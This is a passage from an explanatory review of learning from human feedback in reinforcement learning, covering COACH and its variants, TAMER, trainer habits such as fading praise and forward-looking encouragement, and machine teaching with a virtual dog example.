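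The claim that people praised the step after a bad dog is less secure. It rests on a one-sided test with Z = 1.71, and a two-sided test would give p of about 0.09. The mean is also well below the median, so some participants must have punished the step hard even though the dog had just improved. All participants had heard the dog described as bad, alright or good, so they may have been responding partly to the description.

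### Comparing an action with the usual one

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that this kind of feedback resembles the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). An earlier version of their paper works out what this implies for a state with three actions. For example, suppose the worst action has a value of 0, the middle one 5 and the best one 10, and the learner behaves perfectly everywhere else. The value of the state is then the average of these three numbers, weighted by how often the learner takes each action.

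| What the learner does in this state | V(s) | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Worst and best equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Almost always the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A trainer gives the middle action +5 when the learner is stuck on the worst action and −5 once the learner has mastered the best. The feedback shifts gradually between these values. If the learner takes the best action with probability p and the worst one otherwise, the middle action has an advantage of 5 − 10p, which becomes negative when p passes one half. The trainer is rewarding improvement, praising a flawed action while it is a step forward and criticising it afterwards.

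Praise for the best action shrinks in the same way. Its advantage is 10 − 10p, where p is the probability that the learner picks that action, so it falls from 10 at the start to 5 when the learner is right half the time, 1 when it is right nine times out of ten, and 0 when it is always right. Trainers call this diminishing returns. The advantage also scales with the size of the change. For a learner that always picks the worst action, switching to the best one has twice the advantage of switching to the middle one.

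Behaviour analysis, the study of how to train people and animals with reinforcement, deliberately teaches all three habits. MacGlashan and colleagues explain why a learner should benefit from them. Fading praise reduces the trainer's work and removes the need to announce that training is over. Large signals draw attention to the most important behaviour. Rewarding improvement gives the learner a direction to follow even when it is far from the target policy and would never find the best action by chance.

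The formula also implies that praise and criticism average to 0 under any policy, because the advantage measures each action against the learner's own average. In the middle row of the table, for example, the learner takes the worst action half the time, for −5, and the best action half the time, for +5. Yet nearly all the trainers in Knox and Stone's records praised more than they criticised. They were probably not giving exact advantages, but they could have been giving the sign of the advantage, since a trainer with one key for "better than usual" and one for "worse" will mostly press the first if the learner usually picks the better of two actions.

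### Checking the formula against the dogs

The 2017 experiment allows a more direct check. Suppose each step gives the dog a reward of −1 and each green tile a further −5, with no discounting. The bad route is worth −13, the alright route −7 and the good route −5. Stepping left and continuing along the alright route is worth −7 in every case, and its advantage is −7 minus the value of what the dog usually does.

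| Dog's usual route | Advantage of the step to the left | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad (−13) | +6 | +9.8 |
| Alright (−7) | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good (−5) | −2 | −10.8 |

The two scales are different, so only the signs and the order can be compared. The signs match in the first and last rows, as they would for any penalty above 2 per green tile, but not in the middle row. An action that the learner always takes has an advantage of 0, whatever the penalties, but people clearly punished the alright dog for its habitual step. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy and evidence against the exact formula.

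Wang suggests that a trainer whose learner stays at the same level for a long time may become disappointed and start to punish behaviour she previously accepted, which would explain the middle row. Participants with an alright dog had already watched it take the long way round twice, whatever they did with the slider. By then they may have expected better from the dog and compared the step with that expectation rather than with what it had been doing. Wang also concedes that the advantage function cannot represent human feedback perfectly.

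If a rating is partly a judgement of the action and partly a comment on progress, that would also explain the middle row, where a mediocre habit earns criticism even though it is no worse than usual. This mixture also fits Ho and colleagues' scripted dog, which still earned praise after a week of perfect walks, when the advantage of each step was 0. The 2017 data can't distinguish the mixture from disappointed expectations.

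### The trainer as critic

To learn from policy-dependent feedback, MacGlashan and colleagues adapted a family of reinforcement learning algorithms called actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second component that estimates the value of each state from the rewards. After each step, the critic reports how much better or worse things went than expected:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

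On average, δ equals the advantage of the action, and the actor uses δ to make that action more or less likely. If a trainer's feedback is already an estimate of the advantage, the learner doesn't need a critic. The Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH) algorithm is built on this idea.

(An unrelated algorithm has the same acronym, which in that case stands for "COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans". Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, used it to train racing cars and a robot arm. There the trainer signals the direction in which an action should change, such as further left, instead of rating it.)

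The policy in COACH has adjustable parameters, written θ. After an action a in state s that drew feedback f, the learner changes them by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. The gradient ∇π(s, a) gives the direction to move the parameters to make action a more likely. Positive feedback moves them that way, negative feedback moves them the opposite way, and feedback of 0 leaves them unchanged. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner getting more feedback on actions it takes more often.

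The dog on tile 4 can go right, left or down. Suppose the learner stores a preference for each move, starting at 0, and turns preferences into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and rescaling the results to sum to 1. Each move then has a probability of one third. The dog goes right and receives +1. For this kind of policy, ∇π/π is 1 − π for the move taken and −π for each of the others. With α = 0.5, the preference for going right rises to 0.33 and the other two fall to −0.17, which raises the probability of going right to 0.45. Unlike TAMER, COACH has no prediction to compare the signal with, so any praise makes the action more likely.

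The proof that this converges has four steps.

1. The policy gradient theorem, which Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999, says how to change θ so as to increase the learner's expected discounted reward. The direction is the sum, over all states and actions, of ∇π(s, a) × Q(s, a), with each state weighted by how often the learner visits it. The weights count later visits for less.
2. The learner takes action a with probability π(s, a). Its average update in state s is therefore the sum over actions of π(s, a) × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a). The probabilities cancel, which leaves the sum of f × ∇π(s, a).
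3. If the trainer's feedback equals Q(s, a) on average, this is the direction in step 1.
4. Subtracting the same number v(s) from the feedback on every action in a state makes no difference on average. It changes the update by v(s) times the sum of all the ∇π(s, a), and that sum is 0 because the probabilities always add up to 1.

Setting v(s) = V(s) in step 4 gives the advantage. A learner that follows this direction in small enough steps ends at a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, though a much better policy may exist.

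Because of step 4, the proof also holds if the trainer doesn't compare an action with exactly what the learner usually does, as the advantage formula requires. She can compare it with what she expected by now, as the participants with the alright dog may have done, provided she applies the same expectation to every action in that state. If she mixes in a separate judgement of each action, the proof no longer covers her feedback, although the extra push will usually be towards the action she wants. MacGlashan and colleagues also note that exact advantages would require her to see inside the learner. In practice she has to estimate its policy by watching it.

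### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action by trial and error and treats all feedback as reward. In a simulated grid of eight columns and five rows, the learner had to get from one corner to the next corner along the same edge while avoiding the six cells between them. Simulated trainers gave one of three kinds of feedback.

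- Task feedback was +5 at the goal, −1 for a forbidden cell and 0 otherwise.
- Action feedback added +1 for every step that matched a best policy.
- Improvement feedback was the advantage of each step under the learner's current policy.

They ran each combination 99 times and cut off any attempt that reached 1,000 steps.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor, but reasonable once feedback could reach earlier steps |
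| Action | Failed, because it looped to avoid ending the attempt | Slightly the best | Good |
| Improvement | Poor for a long time, and still failing after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Very poor at first, and no improvement in 100 attempts in 29% of runs | The best |

COACH performs best in the last row because the simulated trainer gave exactly the signal that COACH assumes. Its results in the other two rows are more useful, because a designer seldom knows in advance which kind of feedback people will give. Wang also tests the effect of how often the trainer responds. With improvement feedback, TAMER failed to converge when the trainer responded to fewer than 60% of steps, while COACH performed consistently from about 30% upwards.

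The comparison is less informative about TAMER than it looks. In the simplified version that MacGlashan and colleagues describe, the learner adds a fifth of each signal to its estimate, whereas the real TAMER moves its estimate towards the signal. Weak praise therefore raises the estimate in the simplified version but can lower it in the real one. The robot study is a better test because it used a full version of TAMER.

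### Feedback on a moving robot

A robot that chooses an action 30 times a second needs a few additions to COACH. MacGlashan and colleagues call the result Real-time COACH.

Because trainers respond late, the program applies each signal to the action from a fixed number of steps earlier. To let a trainer express strength with a few buttons, it adds up signals that come in quick succession. And to let one signal affect a series of actions, it keeps an eligibility trace, which is a running record of recent actions that fades over time:

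e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

θ ← θ + αfe

At each step, the program multiplies the record e by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds an entry for the latest action that feedback could refer to. When feedback arrives, the program applies it to every action in the record, weighted by how much of that action's entry remains. With λ = 0, the feedback applies only to the latest of these actions.

Real-time COACH keeps several traces with different values of λ, and the button the trainer presses determines which one applies. Wang reports that some trainers in a pilot study gave feedback so often that learning became unstable. Using one trace with a short memory for frequent signals and another with a long memory for judgments of a whole sequence reduces this problem.

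The TurtleBot in the experiment was a small wheeled base with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds it chose to move forward or backward, turn either way, or stay put. The trainer held a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. For +1 and −1, λ was 0.95, so an action two seconds before the signal kept about 4% of its weight. For +4, λ was 0.9999, so an action a minute before the signal kept 83%.

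The trainer taught five behaviours with a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

- Push–pull: approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- Hide: back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- Ball following: go to the ball.
- Alternate: go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- Cylinder navigation: go to the cylinder.

The last two behaviours took some planning. For the alternating behaviour, the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away once it was close, then taught it the same with the cylinder. When both were present, the robot went back and forth between them. For cylinder navigation, the trainer used luring, a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and finally pressed +4 to reinforce the whole trip. Afterwards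 the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

COACH learned all five, each in under two minutes including checking the result. TAMER learned the first three and failed on the last two. It had no way to reinforce a long series of actions, and it tended to forget earlier lessons.

The trainer, however, was a co-author who knew how both algorithms worked and deliberately used fading praise and signals of different sizes, a style of teaching that COACH was designed for and TAMER was not. MacGlashan and colleagues present the results as qualitative and give no success rates over repeated attempts. The study shows that COACH can learn quickly on a physical robot from someone who understands it, but leaves open whether the Mechanical Turk participants could have taught it as well.

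### How praise can undo a lesson

MacGlashan and colleagues set up a situation in which TAMER reliably forgot a behavior it had learned. The robot had to stay still whenever the ball was present and move forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal, and then taught it to move forward for the cylinder alone. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed, but after the trainer rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

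TAMER predicts the size of the trainer's signal and picks the action with the highest prediction. Suppose that, with both objects in view, it predicts 5 for staying and 3 for moving, and that each new signal moves a prediction 60% of the way towards the signal. A single +1 for staying lowers that prediction to 5 + 0.6 × (1 − 5) = 2.6, which is below 3, so the robot moves. The reward discouraged staying, even though it was positive, because it was smaller than TAMER had predicted. Likewise, if the prediction for a bad action is −5, a mild punishment of −1 raises it to −2.6.

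Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) argue in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that TAMER could in principle cope with changing feedback. At any moment the best action in a state has the highest advantage, so a learner with up-to-date predictions for every action would still choose correctly. The robot failed because its prediction for staying was up to date, while its prediction for moving dated from earlier in training, when the trainer gave more positive feedback.

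Participants in Ho and colleagues' study gradually reduced their praise for a scripted dog. Fading praise like this is riskier for TAMER than silence, which TAMER ignores. In COACH, weak praise still makes the correct step more likely. Silence is also safe in COACH, because a signal of 0 means that the action was about as good as usual, so the policy doesn't change. This holds even when trainers fall silent because they are satisfied, which Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning can misinterpret.

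### The missing discount factor

The convergence proof covers only feedback of a certain form, and people may give other kinds. Shah and colleagues examined three: the immediate reward of each step, a 1 or 0 for whether the action matches the target policy, and the advantage. They found that the original COACH can behave sub-optimally because it never uses the discount factor.

Shah and colleagues illustrate this with five states in a row, where the learner starts in the middle. Going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 and then nothing. Left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is more than 10 only if γ is above 0.6. They argue that COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when the task has a discount factor of 0.5 and right is better by 10 to 9. A trace with λ below 1 does discount later feedback, but COACH still gives late updates in an episode the same weight as early ones,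 whereas the policy gradient theorem gives them less.

They say in the abstract that the original algorithm can fail in this way under all three kinds of feedback, but in the body they say that, by MacGlashan and colleagues' own argument, it should converge under advantage feedback. The problem is therefore clearest for the other two kinds.

Their repair, E-COACH (for "episodic"), keeps the trace from fading during an episode (λ = 1) and multiplies feedback at step t by γᵗ. Each action then gets credit for the discounted total of all feedback that follows it. REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for maximising reward, does the same, and Shah and colleagues use known results about such methods to prove convergence for all three kinds of feedback. Under advantage feedback, the later signals do no harm because each is 0 on average. In a simulated ten-by-ten grid, E-COACH and Q-learning did well with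 all three kinds, while TAMER did badly with immediate rewards and had difficulty with advantages.

However, this repair makes E-COACH add up future feedback again, so it is as vulnerable to positive reward cycles as any other reward-maximising learner. Shah and colleagues' proof for the 1-or-0 feedback assumes that a learner that follows the target policy collects 1 + γ + γ² + … without end. This is true of a continuing task, but the dog's walk ends at the house, so the proof fails there. On tile 4, going in earns 1 and ends the episode. Stepping back to tile 3 earns 0 and returning earns 1, so a dog that repeats this forever collects γ/(1 − γ²), which is 4.7 at γ = 0.9. For any γ above about 0.62, the dog collects more by pacing outside than by going in.

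The eligibility trace in the original COACH carries a milder form of the same risk. An action's credit is the feedback on that action, plus λ times the next signal, plus λ² times the one after, and so on. This is the formula for the return, with λ in place of γ. The later terms average out if the trainer gives exact advantages, but not if she leans towards praise, as most people do. The risk was small for the +1 and −1 buttons on the TurtleBot because their trace had almost vanished after two seconds. The fast time step similarly kept the risk small for Pilarski and colleagues' prosthetic arm.

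### From hand-made features to pixels

MacGlashan and colleagues designed the TurtleBot's visual features by hand to pick out the ball and the cylinder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues replaced these features with a neural network that works directly from images. They called the result Deep COACH and tested it in Minecraft, a game set in a three-dimensional world of blocks.

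Like Deep TAMER, Deep COACH first trains the front of its network to compress images from random play, and it stores the trainer's feedback for reuse. Each stored item is a window of up to ten steps that ends with a feedback signal. The program repeatedly draws windows at random and learns from them.

Reusing old feedback conflicts with the idea behind COACH that a trainer's +1 is a comment on the learner's progress at that moment. Ten minutes later, the learner may have moved on to something better, and the same +1 would push it back toward the old behavior. Arumugam and colleagues multiply each stored step's contribution by the ratio of the action's probability under the current policy to its probability when the step happened. If the learner used to take an action half the time and now takes it one time in twenty, the old praise counts for a tenth as much. This reduces the weight of outdated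 praise but can't turn it into criticism.

The last change Arumugam and colleagues made keeps the learner's action probabilities close to equal, while the learner always takes the most probable action. A few feedback signals are then enough to change what it does. They found that without this change, the older version of COACH could get stuck repeating one action regardless of feedback.

The experiments used two tasks, walking to a gold block in the middle of a room and patrolling the edge of the room clockwise. Two of the co-authors trained the agents, using fewer than 100 signals and 10 to 15 minutes per task. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach the gold block consistently after a few episodes, but the older COACH, working from the same compressed images, did not. On patrol, Deep COACH circled the room but occasionally cut across the middle, and it usually recovered after a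 few more updates. Deep TAMER stopped often, and in some trials it permanently lost what it had learned.

The results come from five runs of the first task and three of the second, by trainers who had built one of the competing algorithms and informally tuned all of them. Arumugam and colleagues did not test whether untrained people could do as well and leave that to later work. The trainers' feedback was mostly criticism at first and faded as the learner improved, but they expected it to fade, so this is weak evidence that feedback naturally does.

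### Do standards rise in longer tasks?

Studies of people by researchers outside the COACH group offer some further support, though none matches the design of the dog experiment. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) proposed that evaluators reward an agent for merely trying at first and later expect it to pursue the goal, so the same behaviour earns praise early and criticism late. To check this, the researchers used an image-recognition network to place similar stretches of behaviour close together on a map, then coloured each point by the feedback it had received. In tasks that required more exploration and longer planning, similar behaviour had received quite different feedback.

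Rising standards would produce this pattern, but so would tired or careless evaluators, or a map that places together two stretches that differ in a way that matters to a person. The dog experiment avoided these problems by holding the step fixed and varying only what came before it. Whatever the cause, the *Pref-GUIDE* result still shows that a model trained to predict a person's ratings, as TAMER is, will face contradictory examples.

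Metz and colleagues list the learner's current policy among the things that affect feedback, and suggest that it affects comparisons less than ratings. A trainer rates behavior against a standard in her head, which she may raise as the learner improves. When she compares two clips, she judges them against each other, so being stricter that day lowers her opinion of both and need not change which one she prefers.

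## Other regularities in how people give feedback

Rising standards are one of several habits of human trainers that make their feedback harder to learn from. These habits fall into three kinds that need different remedies, though researchers tend to call them all biases.

- A strategy is a habit that carries information for a learner equipped to interpret it. Silence from a trainer who punishes every mistake is one example, and praise that fades as the learner improves is another.
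- A systematic error misleads in the same direction every time, so more feedback only makes the learner more certain of the wrong thing.
- Noise misleads in no particular direction, like a slip of the finger, and averages out if the trainer gives enough feedback.

The same feedback habit can be a strategy with one learner and useless to another. TAMER learns nothing from silence, for example, but I-SABL learned from it. A designer can therefore test whether a habit is a strategy by checking whether a learner that models it does better than one that doesn't. To tell random mistakes from systematic ones, the designer can collect more feedback of the same kind and see whether the mistakes cancel out.

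### Praise for the next step

The four readings of "+1" all assume that the trainer is responding to something the learner has already done. Thomaz and Breazeal found that people don't always use praise that way. MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen* describes the video game they used, in which a virtual agent named Sophie has to bake a cake. She can turn left or right, and pick up, put down and use the items in the kitchen. The trainer moves a slider to send her a reward between −1 and 1.

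Eighteen people trained Sophie in the laboratory. Thomaz and Breazeal told them that they could not communicate with her directly and could only give periodic feedback on how she was doing. All but one taught her to bake the cake, though how long it took depended heavily on how they used the feedback slider. They rewarded her both for what she had done and to encourage what she seemed about to do.

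Suppose Sophie has just put the flour down in the wrong place and is now facing the eggs. The trainer pushes the slider up, meaning "yes, pick those up". A learner that credits the last action learns that it was right to put the flour there. TAMER would make the same mistake with the owner who shouts "No!" at a dog staring at a cupcake.

A trainer who gives guidance looks unreliable to a learner that can't recognise it. Suppose one in five of her signals encourages the next step, the rest judge past actions with 95% accuracy, and half of Sophie's past actions were right. Her signals then match the last action in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 of cases. Policy Shaping would estimate her consistency at 0.86 and trust all her signals a little less. But the extra mistakes are all praise for wrong actions, because encouragement is always positive. Some of the bias towards praise in trainers' records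 may therefore be guidance that the researchers counted as evaluation.

Thomaz and Breazeal responded by giving people other ways to express what they were using the slider for. In one version of the game, Sophie looked at the objects she was considering before she acted, and looked for longer when there were more of them. During that pause, the trainer could draw a yellow outline around an object to steer her next action. Another version had a separate button for encouragement. About 200 people took part in the follow-up studies, some of which used a robot called Leonardo. According to MIT Media Lab's summary of the work, learners designed around these habits generally learned more quickly and effectively.

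The encouragement button is better evidence than the guidance channel that people's forward-looking praise had been confusing the learner. The guidance channel alone can't show this, because a trainer who can point at the eggs provides more information than one who can only approve or disapprove, so the learner might improve even if it had interpreted the slider perfectly. The button gives the learner no information about what to do. When trainers had it, they used the evaluation channel less for encouragement, and the learner's performance improved. That makes forward-looking praise a strategy that the original learner misinterpreted. It would look more like an error if a learner that could tell guidance from judgement learned no faster than one that couldn't.

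### Telling and judging

If people want to guide a learner's future actions, a designer can let them. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, compared two groups of ten people who trained a car in the Mountain Car task. One group told the car to accelerate left or right on its next step, while the other could only agree or disagree with the action the car had just taken. No participant had experience with machine learning, and all heard the solution beforehand.

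An instruction usually carries more information than a verdict. Choosing one of eight actions conveys three bits, while "right" or "wrong" conveys one. Bignold and colleagues offered only two instructions, so an instruction and a verdict each conveyed one bit. Even so, the people who gave instructions were almost twice as accurate as those who gave verdicts, measured against the known best policy, and they advised the car on almost twice as large a share of its steps.

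Since nobody can be more than 100% accurate, "almost twice" means the judges could not have been much more than 50% accurate, about the same as pressing keys at random. Yet Loftin and colleagues' volunteers, who judged where a dog ran, mislabelled fewer than one action in ten. Bignold and colleagues propose delay as the explanation. Participants had half a second to respond to each step unless they adjusted the speed. A late judgement applies to the car's next action, which may be quite different because an untrained learner acts almost at random. A late instruction usually does no harm, because the best action is mostly the same from one position to the next. The instructors' mistakes fit this account, since they cluster in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes.

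Too much agreement from the judges could also explain the low accuracy, even without any delay. They agreed with the car 66% of the time, but an untrained car that picks at random among its three actions (left, right and coasting) is right only a third of the time. Someone who agreed with two thirds of its actions regardless of what it did would be correct in 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/3, or 44%, of cases. Delay would add noise that a program can partly remove by assigning each signal to earlier actions, as TAMER does, whereas indiscriminate agreement would be a systematic error that no shift in time can correct. Moving every verdict back one step and measuring accuracy again would show which matters more, but Bignold and colleagues didn't report doing so.

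The sample is also small, and the statistical standard is loose. Bignold and colleagues counted any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant, which is the exact p-value of one of their own results. The difference in how often people gave advice (p = 0.11) counts as significant only because of this threshold, but the difference in accuracy is far larger and does not depend on it.

### From describing to evaluating

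*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* studied 104 human teacher-learner pairs and found that teachers moved from describing to evaluating as the learner improved. In each round, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot around a field of coloured shapes and collect as many as it could. Only the teacher knew what the shapes were worth. An object's colour determined whether it was worth positive or negative points and its shape determined how many, and these rules differed between teachers. After each round, the teacher could type any message. There were 124 possible collections, so writing "pink squares are good" was much easier than dictating the best one.

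The order makes sense because how informative an evaluation is depends on the behaviour it evaluates. If a learner collects two pink squares and a yellow circle and then reads "not a good move", it can't tell which objects were bad. A description identifies them. Once the learner is mostly collecting the right objects, "great job" confirms all of them at once.

Teachers might also have switched to short praise because they were tired of typing, but tiredness wouldn't explain why they went back to describing on the sixth of the ten levels, where learners did badly. This happened on only one level, though, and the program that sorted the messages into types made some errors. A study that made the learner fail at random moments would be a stronger test.

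Comparing different learners is another way to tell whether the teachers' habits carried information. The researchers built a "literal" program that took messages at face value and a "pragmatic" one that made two extra assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher wrote "top left" without saying whether it was good, the pragmatic program took it as approval, and it assumed that anything the teacher didn't mention was probably not worth collecting. A third program, a neural network, learned from the human pairs' conversations how to interpret messages. The researchers then paired these programs with 148 new people.

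| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8% |
| Human learners in the original pairs | 44.3% |

The pragmatic program beat the literal one by about 8 percentage points and came close to the human learners, who had the advantage of seeing their scores. The teachers' omissions therefore carried information that the pragmatic program could use. This is the clearest case of a strategy among these studies, because the researchers changed only how the learner interpreted the messages.

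The assumptions helped most with descriptions. When the researchers trained the programs on randomly chosen messages of one type, the literal program scored 40.6% with descriptions and the pragmatic one 58.2%. The pragmatic program scored 50.4% with evaluations alone and 31.7% with instructions alone. The programs also improved more from one level to the next with live teachers than with old messages (p = 0.02), presumably because a live teacher could respond to what the program had just done.

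### What the trainer can see

Because feedback depends on the learner's behaviour, designers can use that behaviour to influence the trainer. People give a lot of feedback at the start of training and much less later, and one way to keep them involved is to make the learner misbehave. In *How Humans Teach Agents* (2012), Knox, Glass and colleagues had a TAMER learner choose actions it rated as worse whenever the trainer's feedback became sparse. Trainers gave more feedback overall, but their learners performed worse than ordinary ones. Some of the extra feedback may have gone to correcting mistakes that the learner would not otherwise have made.

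A less drastic approach is to show the trainer something about the learner. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues added a bar chart above the Tetris board for two groups of trainers. Each bar showed one group how many lines the learner had cleared in a game, and showed the other how uncertain the learner was about a move. A third group saw the ordinary game. People trained the learner over the internet as often as they liked for seven days, and 51 of the 70 recruits provided usable data.

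| Display | Trainers | Length of training in moves | Feedback signals | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | | | 926.5 |
| Past performance | 16 | 565% more than with no display | 165% more | 1,241.8 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 274% more | 390% more | 645.1 |

Both displays increased the total amount of feedback (p = 0.034 for performance and 0.016 for uncertainty). People who saw the scores gave only about 40% as much feedback per move as the group with no display, but they kept training for a very long time. People who saw the uncertainty gave about 30% more feedback per move than the group with no display.

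The abstract says that the learner's performance increases only when trainers see performance information. But neither difference in lines cleared was significant (p = 0.267 and 0.24), so the ranking of the three groups could be due to chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge this in the body of the paper and attribute it to the small group sizes.

If the lower score in the uncertainty group is real, the formula behind the bars may explain it. The program calculated uncertainty as a weighted sum of the distances from the current board to the three most similar boards on which it had received feedback, with weights of 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15. If those distances are 10, 12 and 14, the uncertainty is 5.5 + 3.6 + 2.1 = 11.2. When the trainer presses a key, the current board joins the list, the distances become 0, 10 and 12, and the uncertainty falls to 4.8. It falls by the same amount whether she praises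 or criticises the move, and whether or not she is right, so a trainer who wants to shrink the bar can do so without judging the move.

Li and colleagues found some support for this. The performance group concentrated its feedback on similar boards, while the uncertainty group spread its feedback much more widely, including to boards with pieces piled up in the middle, where Li and colleagues thought feedback would do little good. In the uncertainty group, trainers who gave more focused feedback had better learners. Li and colleagues use the management maxim "you get what you measure" to summarize the pattern.

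That would make the extra signals a systematic error that the designer introduced by choosing what to display. However, the study didn't check whether the individual signals were right. If a strong Tetris player agreed with most of them, the trainers would have been giving accurate feedback where it wasn't useful. If she agreed with about half, they would have been pressing keys just to move the bar.

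A score is safer to display because the trainer can raise it only by teaching well. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) recruited 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, to train a TAMER learner to play a version of Super Mario, and analysed the data of 498. Up to four relatives or friends trained separate learners in the same room for 15 minutes. Everyone saw a chart of their own learner's scores, and some also saw a leaderboard showing how the others were doing. The leaderboard didn't significantly increase the amount of feedback, but it significantly improved the learners, especially the best ones.

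### Changing the lesson

Over the 15 minutes, the museum visitors' learners tended to get better at first and then worse. The researchers, who had watched the sessions, attribute the decline to a change in what people taught rather than to fatigue, although the amount of feedback also rose and then fell steeply. At first people taught Mario to run to the right, which completes the level and earns 100 points. Once he could do that, many moved on to tricks that earned nothing, such as picking up a mushroom, and to teach these they first had to stop him from running to the right.

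This feedback was wrong by the game's score but correct by the trainer's new target policy. The drift is therefore a strategy if the learner can tell that the lesson has changed, and a systematic error if it can't. The learners discussed so far assume that the trainer has one target policy throughout. For an action-signalling learner, each treat for running right multiplies the odds that running right is correct by 7.4, so after ten treats it needs ten shocks to return to its starting odds. A TAMER learner that moves halfway towards each signal adapts much faster. Its prediction would drop from 1 to 0 after one signal of −1, and to −0.5 after a second.

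Li and colleagues based this explanation on observation and didn't count how many museum visitors changed their goal. Asking trainers at intervals what they were teaching would test the explanation directly. If most of them were still teaching Mario to run right when his score fell, fatigue or carelessness would become the better explanation.

Some feedback was noise. The researchers excluded 63 people, some of whom got stuck and alternated between praise and criticism in quick succession. Such feedback contains no information about Mario, so modelling the trainer can't recover any.

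### Strength of feedback

The museum visitors had only two keys, but they could press them repeatedly, and the program added up the presses. To test whether the number of presses mattered, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded sessions to new learners, giving some the original weighted feedback and others only its sign, so that five quick presses counted the same as one. Both groups improved at first and then declined when the lessons changed, but only the learners with weighted feedback recovered.

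The strength of feedback is informative, and a scale that discards it makes it harder for a learner to follow a change of lesson. TAMER averages signals, so a burst of strong criticism can outweigh many earlier mild rewards. A learner that receives only whether each signal is positive or negative has to wait for enough contrary signals to accumulate.

The learners in the replay didn't choose the recorded moves, so a trainer could not respond to what they had learned. In a live session, someone with a plain yes-or-no button might notice that Mario wasn't responding to the feedback and press the button more often. The result shows what the learner loses when a designer discards the strength of feedback after the fact, but not what happens when people know from the start that they can't express it.

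The researchers also tested whether feedback could be read from trainers' faces instead of key presses. They filmed every trainer and told some of them that their facial expressions would help to train Mario, although the program used only the keys. A neural network then used two seconds of video around each key press to predict whether the trainer had pressed the positive or negative key. Its accuracy was 66% for trainers with neither a leaderboard nor instructions about their faces, 70% for those with the instructions, 73% for those with a leaderboard and 78% for those with both, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Trainers made larger expressions when they were told that their faces mattered or when they were competing on a leaderboard.

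In the same study, wrong signals made learners perform much worse. In three of the four groups, learners that received the network's guesses instead of the real key presses did only a little better than learners that received random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, they scored about 10, half the score of learners that received the correct sign every time, though Li and colleagues describe these results as close. A live system would have a harder task because it would also have to work out whether a smile was related to Mario, whereas the network in this test already knew when the trainer had pressed a key.

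## How far human teachers fall short of an optimal teacher

A learner can be hard to train because it misreads its trainer or because its trainer teaches badly. To separate these causes, a researcher needs to know how quickly the best possible teacher could have taught the same learner the same thing. Machine teaching researchers compute this by starting from the conclusion a learner should reach and finding the least data that would lead that particular learner to it.

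In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) worked out the optimal way to teach a virtual dog that learns from reward and punishment, then asked people to train the same dog.

### Teaching as a sequence of decisions

The best signal for one step isn't always the best for the whole lesson, because each signal changes what the learner does next and so which steps the teacher can comment on. Choosing signals is therefore a sequential problem of its own. Chuang and colleagues describe it in the same terms as any other reinforcement learning problem, with the learner as part of the teacher's environment:

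- The teacher's state consists of where the learner is, what it just did, where that took it, and its internal state, meaning the table of values from which it picks its actions.
- The teacher's action is the signal it sends, which can be any number.
- Each step costs 1 until the learner's policy matches the target policy.
- After each signal, the learner updates its table and chooses its next action from it.

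The optimal teacher is the rule for choosing signals that minimizes the expected total cost, and so the expected number of steps. The cost is averaged because the learner acts partly at random. Other costs are possible; *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018), for example, also counts the total amount by which the teacher manipulates the learner's rewards.

Chuang and colleagues searched for the optimal teacher with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for problems with continuous actions. They trained it on simulated dogs for 5,000 episodes, kept the version that did best in tests, and averaged the number of steps it needed over 1,000 runs.

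### A dog that starts one step from home

The dog's garden is a row of four tiles with the door of its house at the right-hand end.

| Tile 1 | Tile 2 | Tile 3 | Tile 4 | Door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | start | home |

The dog can only go left or right. Going through the door puts it back on tile 4, and going left from tile 1 leaves it where it is. The trainer has to teach it to go right from every tile. All its values start at 0, so at first it picks a direction at random. Later it takes the direction with the higher value, except on one step in ten, when it moves at random. On those steps a squirrel appears and the dog runs towards it, so the trainer can see that the dog didn't choose the move.

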